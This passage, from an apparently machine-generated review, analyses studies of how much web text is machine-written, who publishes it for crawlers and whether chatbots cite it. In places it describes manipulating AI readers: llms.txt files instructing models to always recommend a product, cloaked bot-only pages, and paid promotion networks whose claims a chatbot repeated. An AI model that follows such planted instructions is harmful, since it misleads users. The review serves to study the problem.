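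flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives a standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 20% of pages and has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.98. The true share is (0.20 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.18 ÷ 0.68, which is about 26%. The correction raises the estimate because missed machine-written pages outnumber wrongly flagged human-written ones. The result depends heavily on the detector's sensitivity. If the sensitivity were 0.50, the same 20% would imply a true share of 37.5%.

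Visokay and colleagues built this reasoning into a larger statistical model that allows error rates to differ between groups of pages. They estimated specificity from 30 crawls made before 2022, when almost every flag had to be a mistake. In those crawls, open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English and another language.

Sensitivity is harder to estimate because nobody has a large collection of real web pages known to be machine-written. Visokay and colleagues used collections of test texts instead. Open Pangram detected between 66% and 100% of the machine-written English text, depending on the collection, but only 36% of the machine-written text in other languages. Visokay and colleagues left out collections that Pangram had used to train the detector, on which it performed almost perfectly. Including them would have overstated the detector's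 sensitivity and so made the corrected share too low.

Neither Bestvater and colleagues nor Dolezal and colleagues corrected their figures. Dolezal and colleagues chose Pangram v3 partly because it made no mistakes on texts of more than 50 words, but they tested only 20 human and 20 machine texts at each length. A detector that gets one text in ten wrong would still have about a 12% chance of a perfect score on 20 texts.

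### Why the same detector gives 10% and 33%

Bestvater et al. and Visokay et al. ran the same open Pangram model on Common Crawl pages collected about a month apart. The first study reported that 10% of English pages were machine-written, and the second reported 33% of English-only pages.

The correction explains little of the gap. Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which suggests a specificity of about 0.99. If its sensitivity is about 0.72, as Visokay and colleagues found on their English test texts, the correction raises Pew's 10% only to about 13%. The corrected estimate would reach 33% only if the detector caught just 28% of machine-written pages.

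Page length matters more. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as login and navigation pages, which removed 42% of the pages in the archives. Pew mentions no minimum length. If 42% of English pages are also too short, and none of those are machine-written, then 33% of the longer pages is 19% of all English pages. Pew may also have included bilingual pages, which Visokay and colleagues counted separately and put at 20%. Combining the two groups lowers the comparable figure to about 16%.

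Visokay and colleagues give a similar range themselves, estimating that open Pangram would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages if nobody extracted the main text first. They don't show how they calculated this range. Pew's 10% lies below it, although they write that the range "brackets" Pew's figure.

The rest of the gap probably comes from how the two teams used the detector, Open Pangram, which gives each text a score from 0 to 1. Bestvater and colleagues flagged pages that scored at least 0.2, a threshold chosen to match Pangram's commercial detector. They ran the detector on all the text on a page, which can include menus and footers that make a machine-written article look more human. Visokay and colleagues ran it on only the main text and set a threshold meant to flag 1% of human writing. The detector flagged considerably more than 1% of real pages from before 2022, so their statistical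 model has to remove many false alarms.

The model is based on good evidence about false alarms before 2022 but much less evidence about later ones. If the detector flags more pages in 2026, there may be more machine-written text, or human-written pages may have changed in ways that trigger more false alarms. The main model assumes that the detector's error rates shifted only once, after 2021. In a small pilot, Visokay and colleagues instead let specificity (the share of human-written pages that the detector correctly leaves unflagged) change gradually. The estimate for the end of the series fell to between 9% and 22%, and they could not tell from the data which version was right. Their published range of 22.9% to 24.4% does not include this uncertainty.

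A second detector, Binoculars, flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that open Pangram flagged in recent crawls. The 24% estimate therefore depends almost entirely on open Pangram.

Pew's 10% and the 33% from Visokay and colleagues could both be roughly right for the pages they describe. About a tenth of all English pages show clear signs of machine writing or editing, and the share is much higher among pages with a substantial amount of text. Those longer pages matter more for a pretraining corpus, since very short pages contribute little text. The one-third figure is only a rough estimate, however.

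### Newer models are harder to detect

In April 2025, He and Govindan used an AI tool from the website company Wix to generate 45 sites, and DeGenTWeb flagged nearly all of them as machine-written. After Wix overhauled the tool in September 2026, they generated 67 more sites, and DeGenTWeb flagged none. The typical Binoculars score had risen from 0.86 to 0.97, which is in the normal range for human writing.

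The researchers then tested DeGenTWeb on sites written by nine models released in 2026, with seven sites per model. It missed every site written by Claude Opus 5.5, Kimi K3 and the three OpenAI models (GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol), and most of those written by Claude Sonnet 5.5. It did much better on MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. When the researchers replaced Binoculars with other detectors, even the best one missed up to 43% of the new Wix sites.

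Pangram's commercial detector did far better. It correctly classified all 1,320 pages that He and Govindan gave it, of which 660 were blog posts from the Wix sites and 660 were pages from 2014. Graphite also had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 write 2,000 articles each. The three commercial detectors it tested each missed less than 2% of the articles on average, and the highest miss rate was 4.9%, for Copyleaks on Gemini's articles. So good detectors can still identify text from the newest models, at least when nobody tries to disguise it. Neither test included machine-written drafts that a person had revised, which may be common on real sites.

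Cost is the main obstacle to using commercial detectors in large studies. He and Govindan estimate that checking 100,000 sites with Pangram would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. They kept Binoculars and describe their results as lower bounds. The measured machine-written share fell from 25.0% among sites that first appeared in the first half of 2025 to 20.9% among those that first appeared in the first half of 2026. He and Govindan suspect that site owners had switched to models that Binoculars can't recognize, which is much more plausible than a sudden return to human writing.

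The same problem may affect the estimate from Visokay and colleagues. They based their correction on test texts from 2025 models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and from older ones. They allow for some change in sensitivity after 2021, but they did not directly measure how often open Pangram misses text from the 2026 models. If it misses more of this text than they assume, the true share is above 24%.

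Counting words and punctuation is a way to check the trend without a detector. Among pages published since ChatGPT's launch, Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in the first half of 2023 to 11.2 in the first half of 2026. Words that language models use unusually often, such as "delve" and "tapestry", rose from 11.9 to 26.0. These counts can't be converted into a share of machine-written pages, partly because people may pick up the habits of the chatbots they use. But they make it very unlikely that detector error explains the whole rise.

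### Where the machine-written pages are

Machine-written text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the domains linking to a site. In August 2026, 11.6% of pages in the top tier contained text that a model had written or edited, compared with 27.5% in the bottom tier. The top tier has only about 900 domains, including WordPress.org and the European Union's domain. The bottom two tiers hold 71% of the pages and account for 79% of the increase in machine-written text since December 2021.

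The share is also lower on institutional sites, about 6% on .edu and .gov domains compared with 30% on .com. Pew's figures are all lower but fall in the same order. Long pages are about twice as likely as short ones to contain machine-written text, which is another reason studies that exclude short pages report higher shares.

The machine-written share is 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English. The size of that difference is uncertain because open Pangram misses a lot of machine text in other languages. Under other reasonable assumptions, Visokay and colleagues got 13% to 18% for pages with no English, but English-only pages had the higher share in every version that allowed the share to change over time.

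Machine-written pages also resemble one another more than human-written ones do. Dolezal and colleagues compared the meanings of pairs of pages, using a measure on which identical texts score 1. Machine-written or machine-assisted pages averaged 0.070 and other pages 0.053, so even machine-written pages usually had little in common. The machine-written pages also scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. The researchers found no significant link between the share of machine-written pages in a month and the rate of false claims. This result is only weakly reassuring, because a difference between individual pages may not show up in monthly averages.

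### The share written for machines

None of these studies measures how much text people publish mainly for machines to read. Detectors only estimate whether a machine wrote a text, so the share meant for machine readers could be well below 24% or above it.

All five studies also miss pages that crawlers can't reach, including much of social media, and most leave out short texts. A forum comment planted to influence a chatbot would usually be too short for a detector to classify.

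To measure intent, researchers would need a random sample of pages and evidence of why each one exists. He and Govindan recorded whether sites had a clear financial incentive, but a site can make money from human visitors. Researchers could ask the owners of a random sample of sites whom they wrote their pages for, and whether they would have published them if no search engine or chatbot could read them. Some owners would not answer honestly, especially those running content farms. Even so, we would learn more about intent by surveying a thousand owners than by running another detector on five million more pages.

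## Who publishes text mainly for crawlers, and what do they gain?

Until such a survey exists, we have to infer this from how site owners make money. Those who earn it from ads need people to open the page, while link sellers only need a search engine's crawler to find it.

He and Govindan looked for sources of income on 10,070 of the machine-written sites they had found and on 13,851 other sites. They searched up to three pages per site for advertisements and affiliate links, and had a language model sort the sites into categories such as shops, services and personal pages. In their Common Crawl sample, 79.6% of the machine-written sites had a clear financial reason to attract visitors, compared with 59.9% of the others. Among sites that Bing returned for how-to questions, the two groups were about equally commercial. Across both samples, personal and organizational sites made up 2% of the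 machine-written sites and 20% of the others.

Owners have five main ways to profit from such pages.

| Business model | Who pays | What earns the money | Must a person open the page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Advertisers, through an ad network | A visitor loads or clicks an advertisement | Yes |
| Affiliate links | A shop | A visitor follows the link and buys something | Yes |
| Selling links | Sites that want to rank higher | The page links to the paying site | No |
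| Promotion in chatbot answers | The firm's own customers | Someone buys after reading the chatbot's answer | No |
| Filler on a business site | The firm's own customers | Someone finds the site through a search and books or buys | Usually |

### Advertising and affiliate links

A content farm funded by advertising earns a small amount when a search engine or news feed sends someone to one of its pages and the advertisements load. Because a language model writes each page for almost nothing, a few visits can cover its cost. If a site earned $5 per thousand visits and each page got ten visits a month, one page would earn five cents a month and 290,000 pages would earn $14,500.

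He and Govindan found a group of about that size. Its 18 sites share one account with AdSense, Google's advertising network, so one payee collects the money from all of them. Each site covers a narrow subject, such as eggs, and has between 8,358 and 26,316 posts, all under the name of one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Among machine-written sites generally, 17.3% of those with an AdSense account share it with another site in the study, compared with 8.8% of other sites.

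Advertisers often don't know which pages they are paying for, because automated systems place the advertisements. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites and sells its data to advertisers, reports that a site called "News 24" falsely claimed Coca-Cola had threatened to stop sponsoring the Super Bowl. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl. Advertisements for Expedia and AT&T, among others, appeared with the story.

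Few machine-written sites are set up to keep their readers. He and Govindan found subscription or donation links on 3.1% of them, compared with 8.6% of other sites, and tools for newsletters and similar mailings on 2.3%, compared with 7.1%. Both gaps appear in every category of site, so the shortage of personal blogs among machine-written sites can't explain them. The researchers conclude that these sites tend to make their money from one-off visits.

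French audience figures fit that conclusion. In *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA*, Krug and Manach (2025) used a panel of 20,000 people to estimate the audience of AI-generated news sites. About 15.7 million people in France visited at least one in October 2025. They spent an average of 25 seconds on a page, compared with 68 seconds on news sites generally. The daily and monthly totals imply that the average visitor came on only three or four days that month. In 77% of cases, the visitor had been on a Google site immediately before.

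These sites were unusually successful, because Krug and Manach had picked them from the ones that Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles, promoted most. Even so, 87% of them had fewer than 250,000 visitors a month. But Jordaan (2026) reports in *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* that, according to Manach, two publishers earned more than $2 million in three months from a single English-language site.

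Such pages need human visitors to earn money, so they are not strictly text for machine readers, but their owners choose subjects and headlines to suit the algorithm that decides whether anybody sees the pages. One journalist whom Manach observed published 500 articles a day, including several versions of the same story, to improve the odds of a recommendation.

Affiliate sites depend even more on human visitors. The owner earns a commission when a visitor follows a link to a shop and buys something. These sites make up about 10% of the machine-written sites that He and Govindan examined and 6% of the others. If a chatbot summarizes an affiliate's review of dog trailers, the reader may buy the trailer without using the link, and the affiliate gets nothing. Affiliates therefore have good reason to write for search rankings, but less reason than the trailer firm to want a place in a chatbot's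 answer.

### Selling links

Because incoming links raise a site's search ranking, some site owners pay other sites to link to theirs. AI-generated news sites in France make money mainly from selling these links and from advertising through Google Discover, as Waugh (2025) reported in *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms*. Manach told Jordaan that about 100 publishers run link farms of more than 20 news sites each, and that some run far more.

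The clearest case of pages with no intended human reader is a group of 32 sites that He and Govindan traced through source code the sites share. Each site publishes generic articles on one subject, such as jewelry or science. None has advertisements or affiliate links, so the owner gains nothing from visitors who only read the articles. All of the sites link to sites in SAPE, a Russian network whose members pay for links. These links become valuable once a search engine's crawler finds and counts them, and the articles are probably there to make the links look natural.

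The researchers inferred the payments from the links and did not see the transactions. They also acknowledge that their program can miss some advertisements, such as those that appear only after a visitor accepts cookies, but it would be surprising if it had missed advertisements on all 32 sites.

Link selling may also be more common than the 79.6% figure suggests. He and Govindan found no advertisements or affiliate links on 1,506 machine-written editorial sites, about half of those they examined. They suggest that many are hobby projects, new sites or abandoned ones. But one of their examples, a gemstone blog called stongle.com, also belongs to the group of 32, so others among the 1,506 may be selling links too.

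### Promotion in chatbot answers

Firms that promote themselves in chatbot answers make money from the resulting sales. Adobe sells software for this kind of promotion, and its guide to the software, *LLM Optimizer best practices*, tells firms that chatbots may cite their content "even if no human ever clicks through".

The guide recommends adding questions and answers based on what people ask chatbots, and joining Reddit and Quora discussions that mention the brand. It also advises regularly updating 10% to 15% of a page's content because language models favour fresh text. Some updates, such as a new price, will help customers, but a trailer firm that rewrites a tenth of an accurate page just to make it look recent is writing for machines.

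The gain is hard to verify because a firm's visitor statistics don't capture customers whom the page influenced but who never visited it. Adobe offers a visibility score that combines how often, how prominently and how favourably chatbots mention the brand. A rising score is not evidence that sales are rising, and according to the guide, ordinary search still brings most websites more traffic than chatbots do.

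Publishers can also sell this kind of promotion. Manach told Jordaan that two of the largest French news publishers now offer branded content designed to get chatbots to mention their clients. The same method can serve political campaigns. Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT has drawn on such sites in its answers.

### Filler on ordinary business sites

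Service businesses are the largest category of machine-written site in He and Govindan's study, at 36%, ahead of editorial sites at 29%. The service businesses include plumbers, heating contractors and behavioural health clinics. Many of the sites amount to a business card and an appointment form, padded with machine-written text.

A heating contractor might publish 50 articles on questions such as why a boiler whistles. Website builders such as Wix can now generate each article from a title and a short description. If the articles bring in one extra repair a year, they have probably paid for themselves.

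It is often unclear whether such articles are meant for people or crawlers. A homeowner with a whistling boiler may find the answer useful, which the contractor would welcome. But the contractor also benefits if nobody reads the article and the extra pages help the site rank higher. The contractor may never have thought about which purpose the article serves.

### Old domains with new text

Site owners can get a head start by taking over an abandoned domain name, because other sites may still link to it if it once belonged to a real organization. Researchers He and Govindan examined 1,669 machine-written sites from Bing's results whose domains had at least one archived page from before 2023. They compared how often these domains had been dormant with how often other sites' domains had.

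| Earlier use of the domain | Machine-written sites | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no archived pages before ChatGPT; apparently unused or parked | 326 (19.5%) | 1.6% |
| Active earlier, but no archived pages from 2020 to 2022 | 229 (13.7%) | 4.2% |

CGS.org belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later hosted blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. HackySackGame.com showed a placeholder page in 2013 and later hosted advice on injuries. Domains like CGS.org are more likely to have useful old links from other sites, while barely used ones like HackySackGame.com probably offered little more than a memorable name.

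The other two-thirds of the 1,669 sites had not been dormant in this way. On the 883 of these with enough archived pages to compare, Binoculars flagged 5.4% of pages from before ChatGPT's launch and 65.3% of later ones as machine-generated. Some owners presumably switched to language models, and others may have sold their site to someone who did.

Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, investigated Brown Brothers Media, a company that buys working publications. It acquired sites covering subjects such as space travel and parenting, then filled them with many thousands of AI-generated articles a month. The company said in 2025 that its network had passed 50 million page views a month, though outsiders can't easily check this. It stopped publishing, at least temporarily, less than two weeks after the investigation appeared, as Harrison Dupré and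 Christian (2026) reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*. An entrepreneur in Serbia operates more than 2,000 revived sites, including that of the Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*.

### How many content farms are there?

NewsGuard's latest available count is 3,749 AI content farms in 16 languages, as Jordaan reported in July 2026. The count covers only news and information sites. According to Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, NewsGuard's tracker includes a site if it meets four criteria:

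- A model produces a substantial portion of its content.
- It publishes this content without significant human oversight.
- An average reader could assume that people wrote it.
- It does not clearly disclose its use of AI.

By March, NewsGuard had counted 3,006 sites and said the number was growing by 300 to 500 a month. The July figure implies growth closer to 190 a month, unless it was already out of date when Jordaan quoted it. NewsGuard sells the list to advertisers who want to avoid such sites, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. Even so, its count is probably far too low. Manach has found about 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French alone by checking who owns the sites, whether their journalists exist and how much they publish.

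There are far fewer publishers than sites. Fewer than 300 publishers, mostly individuals or tiny firms, launched more than three-quarters of the sites Manach found. If one of them registers another thousand domains, the number of sites jumps without any new publisher entering the business.

DoubleVerify, which sells advertising measurement, counts low-quality AI-generated sites of all kinds. Using its data, Flynn and Fischer (2026) report in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* that the number of such sites rose more than fivefold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their traffic quadrupled. Monthly requests for advertisements on their pages grew from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. A request is only a call for an advertisement to fill a space on the page, so these figures don't show how much the sites earned.

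### Pages that only machines see

Some publishers make separate versions of their pages for machines. The most common is llms.txt, the site map for language models. In July 2026, 11.7% of the hosts that Common Crawl sampled returned a text file at /llms.txt. Ahrefs, a marketing-software company, found one on 28% of the domains using its analytics (Linehan, 2026, *We Analyzed 137K Sites*), but its customers are more interested in search optimization than most site owners.

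Many site owners may not know that they have an llms.txt file, since Wix alone produced 41% of the files in Common Crawl's collection. Domain sellers generated another 2.5%, which advertise to language models that the domain is for sale. Attempts to manipulate the model are rare. Common Crawl found only 102 files with promotional instructions, such as to always recommend a product or never mention competitors, though it searched for particular phrases and will have missed some.

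AI systems seldom fetch these files. In Ahrefs' study, the few files that received any requests got about 22,000 in May 2026, and only 1.1% of those came from bots that retrieve pages for AI search. Coding assistants, other AI agents and the services that support them accounted for 10.5%. *The llms.txt file most AI crawlers still ignore* (Bernstein, 2026) reports similar results from a smaller test by a marketing agency. OpenAI's crawler fetched llms.txt seven times across 83 sites in 12 weeks, compared with 3,990 times for robots.txt. Meta's crawler was the exception and fetched llms.txt 193 times.

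Google says in its search guide that site owners don't need an llms.txt file for their sites to appear in AI answers, but its Chrome team has added a check for the file to a tool that audits websites. John Mueller of Google called the file a "temporary crutch" for AI coding tools. According to specification.website, no model vendor discloses whether its crawlers read it.

The files may matter more for training than for search. In Ahrefs' study, training crawlers fetched them about five times as often as AI search bots did, and a training crawler needs only one visit to copy a file. Common Crawl also deliberately requested the files in July, so its archive now holds more than half a million of them. But many consist mostly of links, so a corpus builder looking for continuous prose would probably discard those.

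Other publishers offer the text of their pages in a plain format that models can read easily. Some use llms-full.txt, a longer companion to the llms.txt file. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports that in one study of adoption, the number of sites with an llms-full.txt file grew from 23 to 2,463, still a small fraction of the number with llms.txt.

A site can also recognize a bot and send it a page that human visitors never see. This is called cloaking, and search engines have long fought it. It can be harmless, such as when a site sends bots a shorter copy of the same text, or deceptive, such as when only the bot's copy calls a trailer the safest on the market. Some site owners use cloaking defensively, to trap crawlers in endless worthless pages.

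There seems to be no good estimate of how common bot-only pages are. Linehan describes a consultant's experiment in which test sites send AI bots a summary and instructions for requesting more, to see whether the bots follow the instructions. This method only works if the site recognizes the bot. A site that identifies visitors by the browser name they report would mistake xAI's fetcher for a person's browser and send it the human version.

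Researchers could find such pages by requesting the same URL twice, once as a browser and once as a known AI bot, and comparing the two copies. They would still miss sites that identify bots by their IP addresses.

### How much web traffic is automated?

Estimates of the automated share of traffic range from about a third to well over half, mainly because companies count different things. All of the companies below sell services related to bots.

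| Company | What it counts | Automated share |
|---|---|---|
| Imperva | Traffic to the applications it protects | More than 53% in 2025 |
| Cloudflare | All web requests on its network | 35.5% in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Cloudflare | Requests for web pages only | 57.4% in the week to 5 June 2026 |

The first figure comes from Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026). It may overstate the share for the whole web because bots concentrate on the kind of traffic Imperva defends, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). TechnologyChecker also reports the second figure, and PPC Land reports the third.

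Cloudflare's two figures are compatible because a person's browser requests images, scripts and other files along with each page, while many crawlers request only the page. If a person's visit generated about two and a half times as many requests as a bot's, bots could make 57.4% of page requests but only 35.5% of all requests. The 60.8% for August in *From Crawled to Published* is probably also a share of page requests. None of these figures describes the whole Internet. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* points out that Cloudflare's page measure leaves out streaming, gaming and email.

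The kind of bot matters more than the total number to someone writing pages for machines. PPC Land attributes 50.6% of traffic to training crawlers and 10.7% to search crawlers. These must be shares of crawler traffic rather than of all page requests, because together they exceed the 57.4% it gives for all bots. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports that AI-driven traffic nearly tripled in 2025 on sites served by the bot-detection company Human Security, but agents acting for users remained a tiny part of the total. If the trailer firm sees more bots in its logs, most of them may be collecting training data, so the firm can't treat those visits as a sign that chatbots are recommending its trailer.

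## Do search engines and chatbots pass this text on?

A crawler's visit shows only that a program has copied a page. To find out whether the text is then passed on, researchers have searched Bing and questioned chatbots, then examined the pages they returned.

Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 random articles from wikiHow, a site of how-to guides. At least one machine-written site appeared in the top 10 results for 43.8% of the searches, and in the top 20 for 63.5%. These percentages are high partly because each search had 10 or 20 chances to include such a site. The 2,470 machine-written sites they found appeared about six times each, which makes about 15,000 of the 200,000 results, or 7.5%.

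Bing's results came from 59,046 sites, but DeGenTWeb could classify only 18,169 of them because the rest did not yield 15 suitable pages. Of the sites it could classify, 13.6% were machine-written, and the true share is probably higher.

Among sites in Bing's top 20, the machine-written ones ranked almost as high as the others, with a median position of 12.0 compared with 11.0. Bing may still have kept many machine-written sites out of the top 20 altogether.

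### What chatbots cite

Findings about Bing or Google may not hold for chatbots, which often cite different sites. In *Navigating the Shift* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues compared four AI systems with Google on 1,000 requests to rank things like smartphones and airlines. They measured overlap as the number of sites in both lists divided by the number in either. The average overlap with Google's top 10 ranged from 4% for GPT-4o to 15% for Perplexity.

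Haofei Xu, Umar Iqbal and Jacob Montgomery found that nearly 30% of the sites cited in Google's AI Overviews don't appear on the first page of ordinary Google results, according to *User First Intelligence* (2026). In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman (2026) found that ordinary Google search was more likely than AI Overviews or Gemini to return popular, government and educational sites. Machine-written text is less common on such sites, so people who ask a chatbot could well get more of it than people who use ordinary search.

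In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about health, politics and the environment to four generative search engines. They collected 26,266 different pages that the engines cited and extracted the text of 19,154. Pangram's detector flagged about 16% of those as machine-written.

| Engine | Different pages cited | Pages flagged | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
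| Copilot | 6,007 | 1,614 | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 5,168 | 782 | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 5,636 | 472 | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 10,453 | 765 | 7.3% |

Some of the reported shares don't match the counts, but shares calculated from the counts rank in the same order. ChatGPT's share is low partly because its denominator includes pages whose text the researchers could not extract.

The share of cited pages that were flagged was 16.3% for health, 13.3% for the environment and 11.1% for politics. The environment had the largest number of flagged pages because the engines cited far more pages on that topic, but the paper's text wrongly describes it as having the highest proportion.

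The 16% is probably too low. Pangram made no mistakes on a test set of 200 human and 200 machine texts. But when Allaham and Diakopoulos tried it on 105 recent articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text, it missed 31%. If Pangram missed the same share of AI-generated pages among those cited and never flagged a human one, the true figure would be about 23%. Humans may have written some of the 105 articles, though, in which case Pangram's actual miss rate was below 31%.

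Most of the flagged pages came from sites that the engines rarely cited. Two-thirds of the sites with a flagged page had only one. A few sites supplied many more, such as biologyinsights.com, where Pangram flagged all 41 cited pages. The audit did not check whether the flagged pages were accurate, so it doesn't show how often machine-written sources caused errors in the chatbots' answers.

### Following paid articles into answers

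The audit also doesn't show how many of the cited pages were meant for machines. The best evidence on that comes from *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which mapped a Chinese network that publishes promotional articles for paying clients.

The researchers began by buying two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor. They checked which other clients the publishing accounts had promoted, then searched for more accounts promoting those clients. They kept accounts that showed signs of coordination, such as posting about a client on the same day as several other accounts. They analysed 1,985 accounts on three platforms and classified 466,357 of their articles as paid promotion. They know of payment only for the two articles they bought and inferred it for the rest.

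On Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, the network's median account had nine followers. With so few followers, the articles depend on search engines and chatbots to reach readers. This is about as close as anyone has come to identifying text written for machine readers on a large scale, though some people may still find the articles through ordinary search. On Baijiahao, which the Chinese search company Baidu runs, the median account had thousands of followers, so the evidence that the articles there were written for machines is weaker.

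In October 2026, Tang and colleagues asked nine chatbots and AI search services for recommendations in nine product categories that the network targets. The answers cited 1,580 different pages the researchers could retrieve. Network accounts had written 4.5% of them. Including likely copies on other sites raised the share to 7.2%, and including every page that named the client raised it to 20%. The last figure is an upper limit because it includes genuine coverage. None of these figures applies to chatbot answers in general, because the researchers chose questions the network was trying to influence.

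Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, relied on the network most. Network accounts had written 18% of the pages it cited, mainly on Baidu's own platform. The researchers could not trace any of ChatGPT's citations to a network account or a likely copy, only to pages that named a client. Their statement that every assistant cites the network's articles is therefore too strong.

It is harder to tell whether the articles changed the recommendations. In a separate test with 14 other questions, the answers named the network's client 52% of the time and a leading brand in the same category 68%. That is a good result for lesser-known brands, but some might have done as well without paying. A comparison with similar brands that had not bought promotion would be more informative than one with category leaders. Clients with more articles were no more likely to appear in an answer.

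Some answers did repeat the network's claims. Its accounts had published 1,185 articles naming one client, a bicycle brand, and many of them called it the king in a hierarchy of "one king and four queens". Wenxin repeated this hierarchy in two of three answers. Google's AI Overviews instead named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

### What happens as synthetic pages accumulate

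Audits capture a single moment and can't show what would happen if the machine-written share kept growing. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated this with 1,000 search questions from MS MARCO, a standard dataset that includes human-checked answers. They prepared three pools of pages:

- **Original pages.** The researchers took ten Google results for each question. A language model judged 51.7% of these pages correct against the reference answer.
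- **Search-optimized pages.** GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, wrote 20 pages per question by combining random selections of the original pages. Its prompt told it to act as an SEO specialist and include distinctive keywords from the originals. The judge rated 66.8% correct.
- **Misleading pages.** The model drafted clickbait without seeing the originals, then replaced facts with plausible errors. The judge still rated 38.4% correct.

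Yu and colleagues' simulation started with the ten original pages for each question and added one synthetic page per round for 20 rounds, so 20 of the final 30 pages were synthetic. After each round, a ranker chose ten pages and GPT-5-nano wrote an answer from them. The two rankers used were GPT-5-nano itself and BM25, an older formula that scores pages by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight.

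The study measured the synthetic share of the pool, of the ten chosen pages and of the pages cited in the answer, as well as how often the answer agreed with the reference. The table shows the results for the search-optimized pages.

| Synthetic share of pool | Share of top 10, BM25 | Share of top 10, model | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
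| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

Half the pool was synthetic, so random selection would have made half of the top ten synthetic. With the rankers, the synthetic share of the top ten was between 68% and 76%. The share was even higher among cited pages, reaching 87% under BM25 and 82% under the model by the last round.

Accuracy barely changed, which is unsurprising because the synthetic pages drew their information from the originals and were more often correct, probably because a page that combines several sources is more likely to contain the answer. The experiment therefore shows that the sources became less varied, not that falsehoods spread. Two originals and about eight rewrites by one model replaced ten pages from ten publishers.

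Yu and colleagues call this a severe collapse in diversity, but they inferred it from the synthetic share and did not measure how much the retrieved pages differed in facts or viewpoint. Some of the "original" pages were probably machine-written too, since they came from the live web.

The misleading pages did much worse. They took 24% of BM25's top ten when they made up half the pool and 19% when they made up two-thirds. Their share of the model ranker's top ten stayed below 0.1% throughout. The misleading pages also lacked the keywords and material from the originals, so the model may have ranked them low because they were less relevant, not because they contained errors.

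Under BM25, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6% by the last round. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the misleading pages, but the answers hardly ever cited those pages. Under the model ranker, accuracy varied between 66.6% and 69.0% from round to round, even though almost no misleading pages reached the top ten. Chance could therefore explain most of the fall under BM25.

### Do retrievers prefer machine-written text?

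BM25 only counts matching words, so it has not learned to prefer a language model's prose. Keywords probably explain much of the synthetic pages' success with it. Many modern retrievers use neural networks to convert the question and each page into lists of numbers, then select pages whose numbers are close to the question's. Some of these retrievers do seem to favour machine-written text.

Dai and colleagues found that neural retrievers ranked machine-written passages above human ones with the same meaning, and named this preference "source bias". Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the result for four retrievers, all of which had been trained on labelled examples from MS MARCO. When they tested retrievers that had not yet had this kind of training, the preference depended on the test dataset. One of these, Contriever,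 favoured human text in both test datasets before it was trained on MS MARCO and machine text in both afterwards.

Huang, Bi and colleagues confirmed this with 13 retrievers and 14 datasets in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026). They scored each retriever from −1, if all its top five passages were machine-written, to +1, if all were human-written. The five retrievers trained mainly on passages labelled as relevant had negative scores on all 14 datasets, though some scores were not statistically significant. The other eight had mixed results. After the researchers trained one of those eight, SimCSE, on MS MARCO, its score on that dataset fell from +0.38 to −0.05.

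Huang and colleagues think retrievers learn a shortcut. In MS MARCO, passages labelled as relevant tend to be more predictable to a language model than other passages, and to use slightly more specific words. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to score passages higher for these features will favour machine text even when it is no more relevant.

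That account is plausible, but predictability alone explains very little. Its correlation with the retrievers' scores was at most 0.033 in size, and Xion and Nejdl's own test of predictability gave results near chance. The retrievers may be responding to other features of style. Either way, developers can reduce the bias. Huang and colleagues reduced it by choosing training examples in which the relevant and irrelevant passages differed less in style, and by removing part of the retriever's numerical representation.

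Companies could also make the bias worse by accident. Xion and Nejdl found that retrievers trained on machine-written versions of a dataset developed a strong preference for machine text. We don't know how large the effect is in commercial search, where many other signals affect ranking. He and Govindan's Bing results show no sign of a strong preference, since machine-written sites ranked slightly lower than others.

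### Search spam before the chatbots

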